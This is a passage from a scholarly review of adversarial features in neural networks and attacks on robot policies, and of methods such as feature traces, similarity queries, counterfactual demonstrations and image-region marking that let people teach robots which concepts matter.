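Another objection is that non-robust features are much less useful outside supervised learning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using supervised learning and three methods that don't use labels. They measured how well a simple classifier could identify the object from what each network had learned, as a fraction of the score after training on normal CIFAR-10 images. In the worst of the four cases, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. In the original paper, which used only supervised learning, the scores were 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples also transferred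 well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. They also question the robustified images. Under a stronger form of attack that limits the change to each pixel, a supervised classifier trained on these images was 12.37% accurate, and one trained with the least robust of the four methods was 0.23% accurate. The first experiment therefore shows that the choice of images affects robustness, but not that images alone can ensure it. The shifted-label result still holds, because the features were useful in supervised training.

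Buckner had suggested that non-robust features might be like a lens flare in a photograph, which shows where the light was but is produced by the camera and is not part of the scene. Such features would be predictive, but they would be artefacts of how networks process images, not properties of the objects. He recommended checking whether a feature reappears under several methods of analysis, and by that test the results of Li and colleagues favour the artefact view. Buckner also warned against dismissing a feature just because people cannot perceive it. Many birds, for example, see real colour contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to humans.

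### Superposition: more features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples to how it stores features. A layer with $n$ units can represent $n$ features without overlap by giving each a direction at right angles to all the others. It can represent many more if the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so the overlaps rarely matter.

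If feature $i$ is active at strength $a_i$ and points in direction $\vec f_i$, it produces a false signal for feature $j$ of

$$a_i \,\langle \vec f_i, \vec f_j \rangle,$$

where the angle brackets measure the overlap between the two directions. A network can learn to suppress small false signals. An attacker can defeat this by activating many overlapping features at once. If 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.2 sends a false signal of 1 to the target. The resulting change to the image would look like noise, because the 50 features may have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

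Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 such networks, varying how often each feature was present from 100% to 10% of the time. When features were rarer, the networks packed more of them into each dimension and became more vulnerable to attack. With one type of attack, the correlation between packing and vulnerability was about 0.99. Making the networks more robust through adversarial training also caused them to store fewer features per dimension. Other factors affected vulnerability too. It dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their packing would predict.

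Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18, an image classifier, as their realistic network. Nobody can count the features in such a network, so they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct ResNet18's internal activity from a small number of active features. The more robust versions of ResNet18 were easier to reconstruct, which they take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351, but a weaker, one-step attack barely changed it.

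This is much weaker evidence than the toy models provide. Activity that varies in fewer ways would also be easier to reconstruct, even if features overlapped just as much. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 directly, so they could test only whether robustness affects it. They acknowledge that superposition may be one cause among several. Superposition could explain the shifted-label experiment. The attack would activate mixtures of features that are useful on normal images, and a new network trained on the attacked images would learn those features.

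### From image classifiers to agents

Peng and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues to explain why people find it hard to list relevant features, but the citation gives only limited support. The users in their pilot study made mistakes about the shapes and colours of objects, which are features that have names. The experiments on non-robust features also used classifiers trained on labelled photographs. An agent usually has no correct label for each action, its score depends on a long series of actions, and it may recover from a single mistake.

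Trained policies are vulnerable to attack. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, credits Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration, in which slight changes to the observations sharply degraded policies trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms. According to a survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), attacks designed for one common algorithm remain largely effective against policies trained with others.

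*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) is the closest test of whether agents learn non-robust features. An MDP is the formal description of an environment, here one of six Atari games. Since actions have no correct labels, Korkmaz looked for alterations that greatly reduce the agent's total score when random noise of the same size does not. She calculated an alteration from a single frame of one game and added it to every frame of another round. On a scale where 0 is the normal score and 1 is the score from always choosing the worst action, the damage ranged from 0.52 to 1.0 across the six games, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 for random noise. A different method of calculating the alteration gave less consistent results, from 0.02 to 1.0.

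The alterations often pushed the agent towards one particular action. In the game CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions became the same action, and the character got stuck. Korkmaz argues that this would happen if the agent used a non-robust feature to decide on that action. Alterations calculated in one game also did damage in others, and in half of the games, one from another game did at least as much damage as the game's own. Adversarially trained policies were still vulnerable to alterations designed for ordinary policies, which did damage of 0.40, 0.76 and 1.0 in three games.

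Korkmaz concludes that the games contain non-robust features that different agents learn. The results fit this conclusion, but they measure sensitivity, and Nakkiran's examples show that a network can be sensitive to patterns that predict nothing. A counterpart to the shifted-label experiment would have to show that a new agent can learn to play well from the altered features alone. Pong and RoadRunner also require very different behaviour, so a disruptive pattern that transfers between them may have more to do with how the networks process images than with information in either game.

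More recent attacks target robots that combine camera images with spoken or written instructions. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) tested seven kinds of adversarial patches, which are small, printed-looking patterns placed in the camera's view. They designed the patches using one set of simulated tasks and tried them on four sets. With a patch in view, OpenVLA, a widely used policy, completed 0% to 10% of its tasks in every set. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) studies a single physical patch that works against different types of robot policies. The attacker selects which object the robot will mishandle by where they place the patch.

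Wang and colleagues also found that one of the patches, designed only to make the robot's movements as wrong as possible, produced internal features in the policy's vision system much like those of the robot's own arm. Their defence uses the joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the image and compares this with where the vision system locates it. Anyone could name the arm's position as a concept and would mark it as relevant. A policy can rightly rely on that concept and still detect it through patterns that nobody would think to mention.

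These patches are plainly visible, unlike the tiny changes that Ilyas and colleagues studied, and the policies learned from demonstrations instead of by reinforcement. Most attacks on agents also don't reveal why they work. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, notes that earlier work shows that agents are vulnerable but doesn't identify which internal components fail. There is therefore strong evidence that policies respond to unnamed patterns, but only indirect evidence that those patterns are useful features of the environment.

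### What this means for a list of nameable concepts

How much an unnamed feature matters to a user depends on how often its value changes. A policy may barely rely on a faint texture in daily use and still fail completely when an attacker sets that texture to its worst value. The texture could also change without an attacker, for example if the owner replaces the robot's camera.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, even a perfect list of concepts omits some of the features the policy uses, and a user who corrects every concept on the list may leave the rest in place. Removing those features also hurts performance, because they help with the task. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal images from 95.25% to 90.83%. Ilyas and colleagues add that as long as a model relies on such features, no explanation of its behaviour can be both meaningful to people and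 faithful to the model.

If the sensitivity is a flaw of the kind Nakkiran describes, a policy may be unreliable even when the user's list is complete. In his example of black and white squares, brightness is the only feature to list, yet the trained network still failed. Better data or earlier stopping would have helped more than a longer list, which would not have helped at all. According to Li and colleagues, the unnamed features depend on the training method, so a developer who retrains a policy in a new way would have to check it again even if the list had not changed.

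Superposition can cause a different problem, even if a person could name every feature in the network and the list included them all, because the features' directions would still overlap. Adjusting how the policy handles "glass" could then also affect how it handles "wet" or "shiny", even though the user had made no mistake. Storing the concepts separately would fix this, but the network could then represent fewer of them.

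One way to rule out features without naming them is to require that changes too small for a person to see never alter the action. Adversarial training approximates this rule and requires no input from the user. But it covers only the changes the developer lets the simulated attacker make, which would not normally include a visible patch. Korkmaz's results also show that policies trained this way can remain vulnerable even to small changes. The rule itself does not cover large, visible differences, such as a glass mug in place of a ceramic one.

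## Teaching an agent a missing feature

Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee across a table, and its owner pushes it aside because it is about to pass over her laptop. If the robot has no feature for its distance from the laptop, it can only interpret the push using the features it has, and may infer that she wants the cup held higher. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) proposed that the robot stop and ask her to teach it the missing feature. She doesn't have to anticipate the problem, because she has just seen it. The method assumes that people who correct a robot know which aspect of the task they are correcting.

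### Feature traces

Bobu and colleagues ask a person for feature traces, which are sequences of states along which one feature steadily decreases. To teach the feature "over the laptop", the robot's owner places its hand directly above the laptop, where the feature is highest, and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. This puts every state along the way in order without her giving any numbers. Bobu and colleagues rejected the option of having her rate many arm positions by how far each one is "over the laptop", because a neural network would need a very large number of ratings and people are unreliable at putting precise numbers on such things.

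Traces are most useful when they differ from one another. For the laptop, she should start at several heights and move away in several directions. To teach the robot about a tilted cup, she would start with the cup upside down and turn it upright.

By default, every trace runs from the feature's highest value to its lowest. When that is awkward, the person giving the trace can specify what percentage of the feature's range it starts or ends at.

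### From traces to a feature

The new feature is a small neural network $\phi$ that turns a state into a number. The learner converts any two of these numbers into a probability that state $s$ has more of the feature than state $s'$:

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

The ordering loss covers every pair in which $s$ came before $s'$ on the same trace:

$$L_{\text{order}} = -\sum \log P(s \succ s').$$

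Training lowers this loss by giving earlier states higher values. The loss uses probabilities, so a few pairs in the wrong order, such as when her hand wobbles back towards the laptop, have a limited effect.

Ordering alone is not enough, because it only compares states within a trace. The network could assign values from 10 down to 6 along one trace and from 5 down to 1 along another. Both would be in perfect order, even though both started directly above the same laptop. A second loss therefore covers every pair of starting states and every pair of end states:

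$$L_{\text{equal}} = -\sum \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big].$$

This loss is smallest when both probabilities are one half, which happens when the two states have the same value. The network minimises $L_{\text{order}} + \lambda L_{\text{equal}}$, where $\lambda$ weights the second loss.

In the experiments, a trace had 31 states on average. A trace of that length contains $31 \times 30 / 2 = 465$ ordered pairs, so ten contain 4,650. The ten starting states form 45 equivalence pairs, and the ten end states form another 45. To keep the ordered pairs from outweighing these 90, Bobu and colleagues included each equivalence pair five times and set $\lambda$ to 10, which gives the equivalence pairs a combined weight of 4,500.

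Most of the 4,650 pairs are redundant, because all 465 orderings in a trace follow from the 30 between neighbouring states. If the owner always moves the arm to the left, the pairs will also contain no information about what happens on the right.

### Rereading the original correction

The traces show the robot what the feature is, but not how much it matters or even whether the owner likes it. An owner who wanted her cup close to the laptop, to keep the rest of the table clear, could give the same traces. The robot gets this information from the push that started the process.

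When the owner pushes the arm, the robot estimates how well its known features can explain the push, and asks for traces if its confidence is below a threshold. It learns the new feature and adds it to its list with a weight of zero. Then it goes back to the push. It works out how the push would have bent the rest of its planned path, adds up the features along both paths, and adjusts the weights $w$:

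$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\big[F(\text{pushed path}) - F(\text{planned path})\big].$$

Here $F$ is the feature totals and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. The robot favors paths with a lower weighted sum of these totals. If the laptop feature totals 6 on the planned path and 1 on the pushed path, and $\eta$ is 0.1, its weight rises from 0 to 0.5. The robot then plans a new path that avoids the laptop and continues from where it was before the lesson.

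In practice, the robot adjusts only the weight of the feature that changed most, which after a lesson should be the new one. Bobu and colleagues chose this rule because earlier research had found that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. The rule also keeps a push's side effects from changing the other weights. For example, a push away from the laptop may also raise the cup a little. Earlier robots could detect that their features did not explain a push, but could then only ignore it or stop the task.

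### What people managed to teach

Bobu and colleagues first taught a real robot arm six features themselves:

- the height of the robot's hand above the table
- how far a cup was from upright
- closeness to a laptop
- closeness to a laptop in a position not used in training
- closeness to a person, with more distance needed in front of the person than at the side
- being above either of two objects or, less seriously, between them

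They compared each learned feature with the correct one at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. More traces reduced the error and made the result depend less on which traces they used. Four traces were enough for height and the fixed laptop. The two-object feature was the hardest to learn, and the network learned only its general shape.

They then asked 12 people to teach height, closeness to a laptop and closeness to a person, using ten traces for each feature. Because of the pandemic, the participants worked online, dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. The features they taught were much closer in quality to the experts' than to an untrained network's. The difference between users and experts was not statistically significant ($p = 0.096$), but a study this small could easily miss a real difference, and Bobu and colleagues don't claim the two groups did equally well.

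The participants all had technical backgrounds, and they were given an instruction video, a manual and a practice feature with feedback on their mistakes. Most importantly, the researchers told them which features to teach and showed them what the practice feature should look like. An owner who has just pushed the arm away from her laptop has to work out the feature herself, and the study did not test whether people can do that. Some participants found the mouse frustrating, so people might do better with a real arm.

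### Compared with learning from demonstrations

The alternative is to show the robot the whole task and let a neural network learn the reward from the raw state. Bobu and colleagues compared their method with a standard version of this, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a reward that makes the demonstrated paths likely. In each of three tasks, the robot knew two features but not a third. The true reward did not depend on one of the known features, the cup's tilt, so that they could test whether the robot learned to ignore it.

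The demonstration learner also received the known features, and its demonstrations averaged 61 states, compared with 31 for traces. Even so, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations. They improved steadily with more traces, while the rewards learned from demonstrations did not improve consistently with more data and varied a lot depending on which demonstrations the learner received.

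The method kept its advantage over demonstrations when the traces came from the 12 users, even though the demonstrations came from an expert on the real arm. When the robot started with no features and had to build its whole reward from taught ones, the method with experts' features still beat demonstrations on rewards that combined two or three features, and did about equally well when the reward depended only on height. With users' features, the method and demonstrations did not differ significantly. Errors in several features may add up, or using a mouse may have made the users' traces too poor. Bobu and colleagues favour the second explanation and expect better results on a physical robot, but they did not test this.

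In both tests with users' features, experts supplied the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights. No novice went through the whole process of noticing a problem, pushing the arm, teaching the feature and ending up with a better robot. The comparison also counts states instead of the person's time, and it uses features the researchers had chosen as suitable for traces.

### Features that are hard to trace

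Each set of traces teaches one feature, so an owner with five unmet preferences has to give five sets. She also needs to find a path along which the feature's value steadily falls. This is easy for distance, but Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know how to trace something as abstract as comfort.

Strict rules are also awkward to teach with traces. Suppose the robot must never cross a line on the table, and a trace of 31 states has 15 on the forbidden side and 16 on the permitted side. Only $15 \times 16 = 240$ of its 465 pairs have one state on each side. In the other 225, both states are equally acceptable, but the ordering loss still pushes the network to give the earlier one a higher value. The network is therefore likely to learn a gradual change in value where the owner wanted an abrupt change at the line.

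Correlated inputs caused more trouble in the experiments. A full description of the scene had 97 numbers, many of which could be calculated from others. With so few traces, the network often picked up accidental correlations. For instance, if the wrist always turns as the arm moves away from the laptop, the network may learn the wrist's angle instead of the distance, so that a feature taught to correct one shortcut is itself another.

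Bobu and colleagues cut the description to 36 numbers, then trained each feature on either the positions or the orientations alone. An automatic rule for choosing between the two was right in about 85% of experiments, but made the feature worse when it was wrong. When they gave the network only the nine numbers that mattered for the two-object feature, it learned the fine detail it had missed, but choosing those numbers requires knowing what the feature depends on.

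Moving the arm also cannot show everything a feature depends on. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) compares ordinary traces with traces that a teacher makes by changing the environment. In one test case, a robot should avoid a laptop when carrying an open cup but not when carrying a closed one. The teacher adds traces marked "no preference" for the closed cup. The researchers made all the traces themselves, so it is unclear how easily users could do the same.

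Finally, feature traces can only add features to the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to turn a user's remarks into edits that can add, broaden or remove features, and in its simulations a method that could only add features did worse as corrections accumulated. But the language-based approach relies on the model's common sense, which fails for unusual personal preferences, while traces work the same way however unusual the preference.

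### Learning all the features at once

An owner who can't break her preferences into separate features might still be able to teach the robot to see the task as she does. In their review of human and robot representations, Bobu and colleagues propose a measure of how well a robot's representation $\phi_R$ matches a person's representation $\phi_H$:

$$\psi = -\min_F \sum_s \big\| F^{\top}\phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \big\|^2 - \kappa \,\dim(\phi_R).$$

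Here $o_R$ and $o_H$ are what the robot and the person observe in situation $s$. The first term is best when weighted sums of the robot's features reproduce the person's features. The second term penalizes the robot's representation by $\kappa$ for each number it contains, which discourages irrelevant features. According to the review, a representation should also take little effort to teach and be understandable to people. It concludes that more structured representations match people's better but require more human effort.

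Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, teach a representation through judgements of similarity. The person watches three robot paths and picks the two that are most alike. Two paths may look different but both stay low and far from the laptop, so someone who cares about those features would call them similar. The learner turns each path into a short list of numbers and measures the squared distance $d$ between lists. If the person picks $A$ and $B$ over $C$, the loss is

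$$\max\big(d(A,B) - d(A,C) + m,\,0\big) + \max\big(d(A,B) - d(B,C) + m,\,0\big).$$

The loss reaches zero once $A$ and $B$ are closer to each other than either is to $C$, by at least the margin $m$. Each answer is a choice among three pairs, so it carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, compared with at most one bit for a choice between two paths.

In simulation, Bobu and colleagues used a robot arm with 2,037 input numbers per path and four features that mattered. They tested the representation by predicting the four features from weighted sums of what the network had learned, which is close to the review's first term. With 100 answers, the representation was no better than the alternatives for learning new preferences, but with 1,000 it beat all of them, including networks trained on the same number of preference comparisons. Those networks often did worse than an untrained one, probably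 because they had learned features that just happened to correlate with the preferences in their training data.

Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each about paths that differed in height and in distance from a laptop. The representation learned from their pooled answers predicted the two features twice as well as an untrained network. It worked about as well for a person whose answers the researchers had left out, so a new owner might not need to answer any similarity questions. But since people's concepts differ as much as Marti and colleagues found, a shared representation could leave out something that only one owner cares about. This study could not reveal that problem because the researchers had told everyone which two features to consider.

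The gains were much smaller than in simulation. Some participants judged similarity differently depending on their viewing angle, and some struggled when two paths matched in height but not in distance. They had to decide which feature mattered more, although the questions were supposed to be independent of anyone's preferences.

### Visual representations from preferences

Both of these methods start from measured positions and angles. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses camera images instead. It adjusts the last layer of a vision network trained on ordinary photographs, using a person's rankings of robot videos. If the person ranks video $A$ above $B$ and $B$ above $C$, the adjustment brings $A$ closer to $B$ than to $C$. The robot then matches the frames of its own video with those of a good demonstration so that the total difference between matched frames, as represented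 by the adjusted network, is as small as possible. It scores its behaviour by how small that total is.

Treating preference as similarity makes the rankings easy to collect, but it loses information. A person might dislike one video because the robot entered a forbidden area and another because it left an object behind. If she dislikes them equally, her rankings do little to train the network to represent them differently. The resulting representation suits one person's preferences in one task, whereas Bobu and colleagues wanted one that would work across many preferences and tasks.

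In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, about 70% of attempts succeeded, roughly as many as with the true reward. Success fell to about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. It was about 10% at most with other visual representations scored by the same frame-matching method, and with ordinary preference learning, which predicts a reward directly from the images. In a harder version, the robot had to push the rectangular objects together and leave the cubes alone, regardless of colour, and about 65% of attempts still succeeded. The learned reward also worked on a different model of robot arm without further training.

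A computer program generated these rankings from the true reward, so they contained no human inconsistency. The comparison with ordinary preference learning is also slightly unfair, because the frame-matching score used ten expert demonstrations as well as the rankings. The other visual representations had the same demonstrations, so the comparison with them is better evidence that the adjusted network caused the improvement.

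In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a real robot arm and human rankings. For each of three tasks, a user ranked 20 sets of videos. The researchers then used the learned reward to generate 200 artificial rankings and retrained the robot's policy on them. The table shows how often the user approved of the robot's behaviour in 15 arrangements of the objects.

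| Task | Before retraining | Tian and colleagues' method, 20 rankings | Ordinary preference learning, 20 rankings | Ordinary preference learning, 60 rankings | 100 human rankings used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hold a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Lift a bag of chips by its edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

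Averaged over the tasks, 20 rankings with this method did as well as 100 used directly; both scored 0.67. This would save meaningful time, since collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. The results for individual tasks are rough because a difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials.

Tian and colleagues also mapped which parts of the simulated images contributed most to each network's output. Their network relied mainly on the objects and the goal, while the one from ordinary preference learning relied more on the robot's arm and the background. The maps don't show whether the network uses an object's colour or its shape. In the simulations, the adjusted network outputs 32 numbers, none of which is tied to a concept such as "handle" or "edge". A user who changes her mind about how the robot should hold the cup cannot edit that preference directly and would have to rank more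 videos.

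## Showing users altered scenes and asking which changes should not matter

Rankings and similarity judgements can change what a network represents, but they give the user no named concept to correct. Peng and colleagues start with concepts that already have names, such as a mug's material. When the robot fails, their system looks for a small change to the scene that would have let the robot succeed. It then shows the user a successful run in the altered scene, which they call a counterfactual demonstration, and asks whether the change should matter.

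### From a failed run to a retrained policy

Suppose the robot has crashed into the coffee table on its way to the glass mug. Its owner can see that it failed but can't tell whether the table, the mug's position or the mug's material caused the crash. The system asks her to demonstrate the task once in the same scene, because it needs a successful example and the robot can't provide one.

The system describes the starting scene $s$ as a list of concept values $\Phi(s)$, which records the objects present and the colour, shape or material of each. An editor changes some of these values, and a simulator or generative model turns the new list back into an image. The system then runs the policy, unchanged, from this altered scene $s^{\text{cf}}$ and compares its actions with the owner's. It looks for the edit $\Delta\phi$ that changes the fewest concepts while bringing the policy's actions close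 to hers:

$$\arg\min_{\Delta\phi} \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(s)_i^j \neq \Phi(s^{\text{cf}})_i^j\big] \quad \text{such that} \quad |a_t^{\text{cf}} - a_t^{h}| < \epsilon \ \text{ for every } t.$$

The sum counts the changed concepts, where $i$ stands for an object and $j$ for one of its concepts. At step $t$, the owner's action, $a_t^h$, and the policy's action in the altered scene, $a_t^{\text{cf}}$, may differ by at most $\epsilon$.

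In the kitchen, the robot still crashes when the system changes the colour of the wall. Changing only the mug, from glass to ceramic, produces a run much like the owner's demonstration, so the system shows her this run alongside the failed one. The search has found a concept that the policy relies on but can't show whether that concept is relevant, so the system asks her whether the mug's material should affect what the robot does.

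If she says no, the system copies her demonstration once for each other material, changing the mug's appearance but keeping her actions. It then fine-tunes the policy on the original and the copies, so that it learns to act the same way whatever the mug is made of. If she considers the glass object a cup and says that material matters, the system makes no copies and fine-tunes on her one demonstration. The cycle repeats until she stops reporting failures.

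The copies save the user a lot of work. "I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs," Peng says in the MIT EECS news article *A faster way to teach a robot*. If a mug can have 81 colours and colour doesn't matter, the copies turn one demonstration into 81.

But a copy is correct only if the same actions would succeed with the new value. This is a safe assumption for colour. Shape is riskier, because it may be irrelevant to the owner's goal and still affect where the robot's fingers have to go. If a copy replaces a mug with a wine glass but keeps her grip, it could teach the robot to drop the glass. The robot-arm simulation in the paper largely avoids this problem, because each action is a complete pick-and-place movement and the policy doesn't control the fingers.

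The condition on the actions can also be too strict. A policy that fetched the ceramic mug by going round the other side of the table would fail the test, even though the owner would be satisfied. As an alternative, Peng and colleagues mention measures that compare whole paths.

### The size of the search

The robot-arm simulation, called VIMA, has 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours. Each object has one of each, so there are $28 + 80 = 108$ ways to change a single concept of one object, and $29 \times 81 = 2{,}349$ possible combinations of shape and colour. A scene can contain four objects: the one to pick up, the one to put it on, and two distractors. Such a scene allows 432 single edits, 78,944 ways to change two concepts at once, and about 30 trillion ways to set every object's shape and colour, even without adding or removing objects.

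Peng and colleagues tried every possibility. To reduce the work, they first checked whether an object's presence affected the policy, because each object ruled out this way saves 108 single edits. They also gave the search privileged information about the ordering of the objects, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have. They suggest replacing the exhaustive search with gradient descent, or with a model that has learned from similar tasks which concepts tend to matter.

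The search takes little compute as long as one edit is enough. But the robot might fail only because the mug is both glass and an unfamiliar shape. If the policy can't handle either property on its own, changing just one won't repair the run, and the search has to try pairs of edits.

### What people learned from altered scenes

Peng and colleagues recruited 20 people, of whom only 10% had worked with machine learning. VIMA was one of three simulated environments in the study. In the other two, an agent had to reach a coloured goal, either directly or by picking up a key and unlocking a door.

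Each participant judged 12 failures, half of them in VIMA. In some, an object had changed, for example in colour, and in others a distracting object had appeared. The rest had a cause outside the list of concepts, such as a goal in a different place. Participants had to name both the object and the concept responsible, or answer "none" if the cause was not on the list.

In all three environments, people identified the cause significantly more often with a counterfactual demonstration than with the failed run alone ($p < 0.001$). The improvement was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most shapes and colours.

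The paper is unclear about whether the same people were in both conditions. It describes the study as between-subject, which means that different people were in each condition, but it also says that participants judged the failed run, then saw the counterfactual demonstration and answered again. It reports 240 responses, which is one per person per task, whereas two per task would have made 480. If the same people did answer twice, some of the improvement could have come from having a second look. In either case, the chi-squared test behind the $p$-values assumes independent answers, but each person gave several.

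The counterfactual demonstrations also made the questions easy. Someone who sees two runs that differ only in the goal's colour can name colour without thinking about the policy. When the cause was not on the list, the system had no counterfactual demonstration to show, and its absence may have hinted that the answer was "none". People could evidently read the altered scenes, but the search had already identified the cause for them.

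Only the user can decide whether the concept matters. When the assigned task made the changed concept relevant, participants correctly rejected the altered scene 79% of the time. For example, if the agent had to go to the blue object, the participant needed to recognise that a successful run to a red one was no use. Participants' answers differed significantly depending on whether the concept mattered to the task ($p < 0.001$), so they were not simply calling everything irrelevant.

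Peng and colleagues conclude that a task definition can leave out people's preferences. However, the researchers assigned the goals, and the wording often showed whether the concept mattered, as in "go to the yellow goal" and "go to any goal", so participants could answer by reading the instruction carefully. The mug owner's instruction, "get my mug", doesn't settle whether glass counts.

In the other 21% of answers, users would have told the system to ignore something important. This is the worse of the two possible mistakes, because the system then makes a wrong copy for every other value of the concept. If a user mistakenly says that an irrelevant concept matters, the system only fails to make copies that would have helped the policy.

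### The value of knowing what to vary

Peng and colleagues also tested whether better answers lead to better policies. They compared four ways of choosing which concept to vary in the copies: at random, with the accuracy of people who saw only the failed run, with that of people who saw counterfactual demonstrations, and with perfect accuracy. They included only failures in which the changed concept was irrelevant, and tested each retrained policy on ten new tasks with the same goal. More accurate choices produced better performance from fewer demonstrations.

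In the two human conditions, the researchers did not retrain a policy on each participant's answers. They varied the correct concept as often as people had identified it in that environment, and chose at random the rest of the time. If people were right with probability $p$, average performance should therefore be roughly

$$p\,V_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,V_{\text{random}},$$

where $V_{\text{correct}}$ and $V_{\text{random}}$ are the results of varying the correct concept and a random one. The two human conditions differ only in $p$, so the gap between them mostly repeats the finding that people were more accurate with counterfactual demonstrations. The gap between perfect and random choices is more informative, because it shows that identifying the right concept is worth the trouble.

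A program also supplied the demonstrations. Human demonstrations would be less tidy, which could make it harder for any altered run to stay within $\epsilon$ of them at every step. No participant demonstrated a task, answered a question based on that demonstration, and then tried the retrained agent.

### Who writes the list of concepts

The method assumes that somebody has listed at least some of the kinds of concept that can vary, and that an editor can change them in a scene. This brings back part of the listing problem, but the list is easier to write because the designer only has to say what can vary, such as colour, shape and material. The user decides what matters. In the pilot study, people had trouble deciding this when they had no altered scenes to look at.

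Adding an unnecessary concept to this list only makes the search longer. If a relevant concept is missing, the system may find no edit that repairs the run and have nothing to show the owner. Worse, it may find a listed concept that changes the behaviour for a different reason. Suppose reflections from the glass make the robot fail, and the list includes colour but not material. In the simulator, making the mug matt black might remove the reflections and let the robot succeed. The system would then ask whether colour should matter, and the owner would truthfully say no. Copies in other colours might never include a clear glass mug with different reflections, which the robot needs to learn to handle.

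Unnamed patterns could mislead the search in the same way. When an image editor repaints a mug, it also alters faint textures across the surface, and the policy may be responding to those textures. The owner would see that the material changed and reasonably conclude that the policy was responding to the material.

The answers a user can give are also coarse. She can make the policy ignore one value of a concept or all of them, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that she might want it to treat blue and green alike and red differently. She would also have to answer again if a concept matters in one task but not another.

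A robot can choose its questions without an image editor by looking at the person's demonstrations instead of its own failures. Merker and colleagues compare how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next. If an owner always holds the cup upright but passes the laptop at very different distances, she may not care about the distance, or she may care but have been concentrating on the cup. The robot judges whether the variation is unusually large by comparing it with the variation in simulated demonstrations, where the demonstrator either did or didn't care about that feature. It then tells her what it is uncertain about. This method avoids the search through altered scenes, but it also requires a list of features, and it can't show which of them an already trained policy relies on.

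### Marking regions of the image

People can also point to what matters in an image without naming it. An earlier system, from *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, instead showed people what the agent was attending to by covering the rest of the scene. This was meant to help them tell whether the agent had misunderstood the goal or didn't know how to reach it. Participants could tell these failures apart significantly better with the masked image than from the agent's actions alone.

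*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents EXPAND, a system that replays part of an agent's video game play to a human trainer. The trainer labels actions as good or bad and draws boxes around the parts of the image that matter. An object detector draws many of the boxes. In the driving game Enduro, for example, it highlights every car and lane, and the trainer deselects the irrelevant ones. Each label also applies to the frames from 0.2 to 2 seconds earlier.

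EXPAND then blurs everything outside the boxes, with several strengths of blur. It trains the agent on the good and bad labels for both the original and the blurred images, and it penalises the agent for evaluating the two differently. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total score the agent expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $f_1(s), \dots, f_g(s)$ are the blurred versions, the penalty is

$$L = \operatorname{mean}_{i,\,a}\,\big|\,Q(f_i(s),a) - Q(s,a)\,\big|,$$

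where the mean covers every blurred version $i$ and every possible action $a$. Guan and colleagues chose blur over blacking out the regions because a black block can mean something in a game.

The first experiments used trained agents and hand-written rules in place of a human trainer. In Pong and a simple taxi game, EXPAND learned to play almost optimally with 35% less experience than methods that used only the good and bad labels. In Enduro, it reached a score of 60 after 80,000 steps instead of 120,000. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than one of those methods. Blurring or cropping images without regard to what mattered did not help, and in some games it made the agent worse.

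Marking the regions didn't take people much longer than labelling alone. In 30 minutes of Enduro, trainers gave an average of 2,026 labels when they also marked regions and 2,405 when they didn't. The agents that received the regions performed significantly better. This test covered one game, with three runs of each method.

The owner can mark regions without a list of concepts. If a cat walks into the kitchen, she can leave it outside the boxes even if no designer thought of cats. But a region contains all of an object's properties. She can mark the mug as important, but she can't add that its material is irrelevant. EXPAND would leave the mug sharp in every copy, so the robot would get no practice with other materials. Blurring is also only one kind of change, so a policy that ignores a blurred towel might still react to a different towel.

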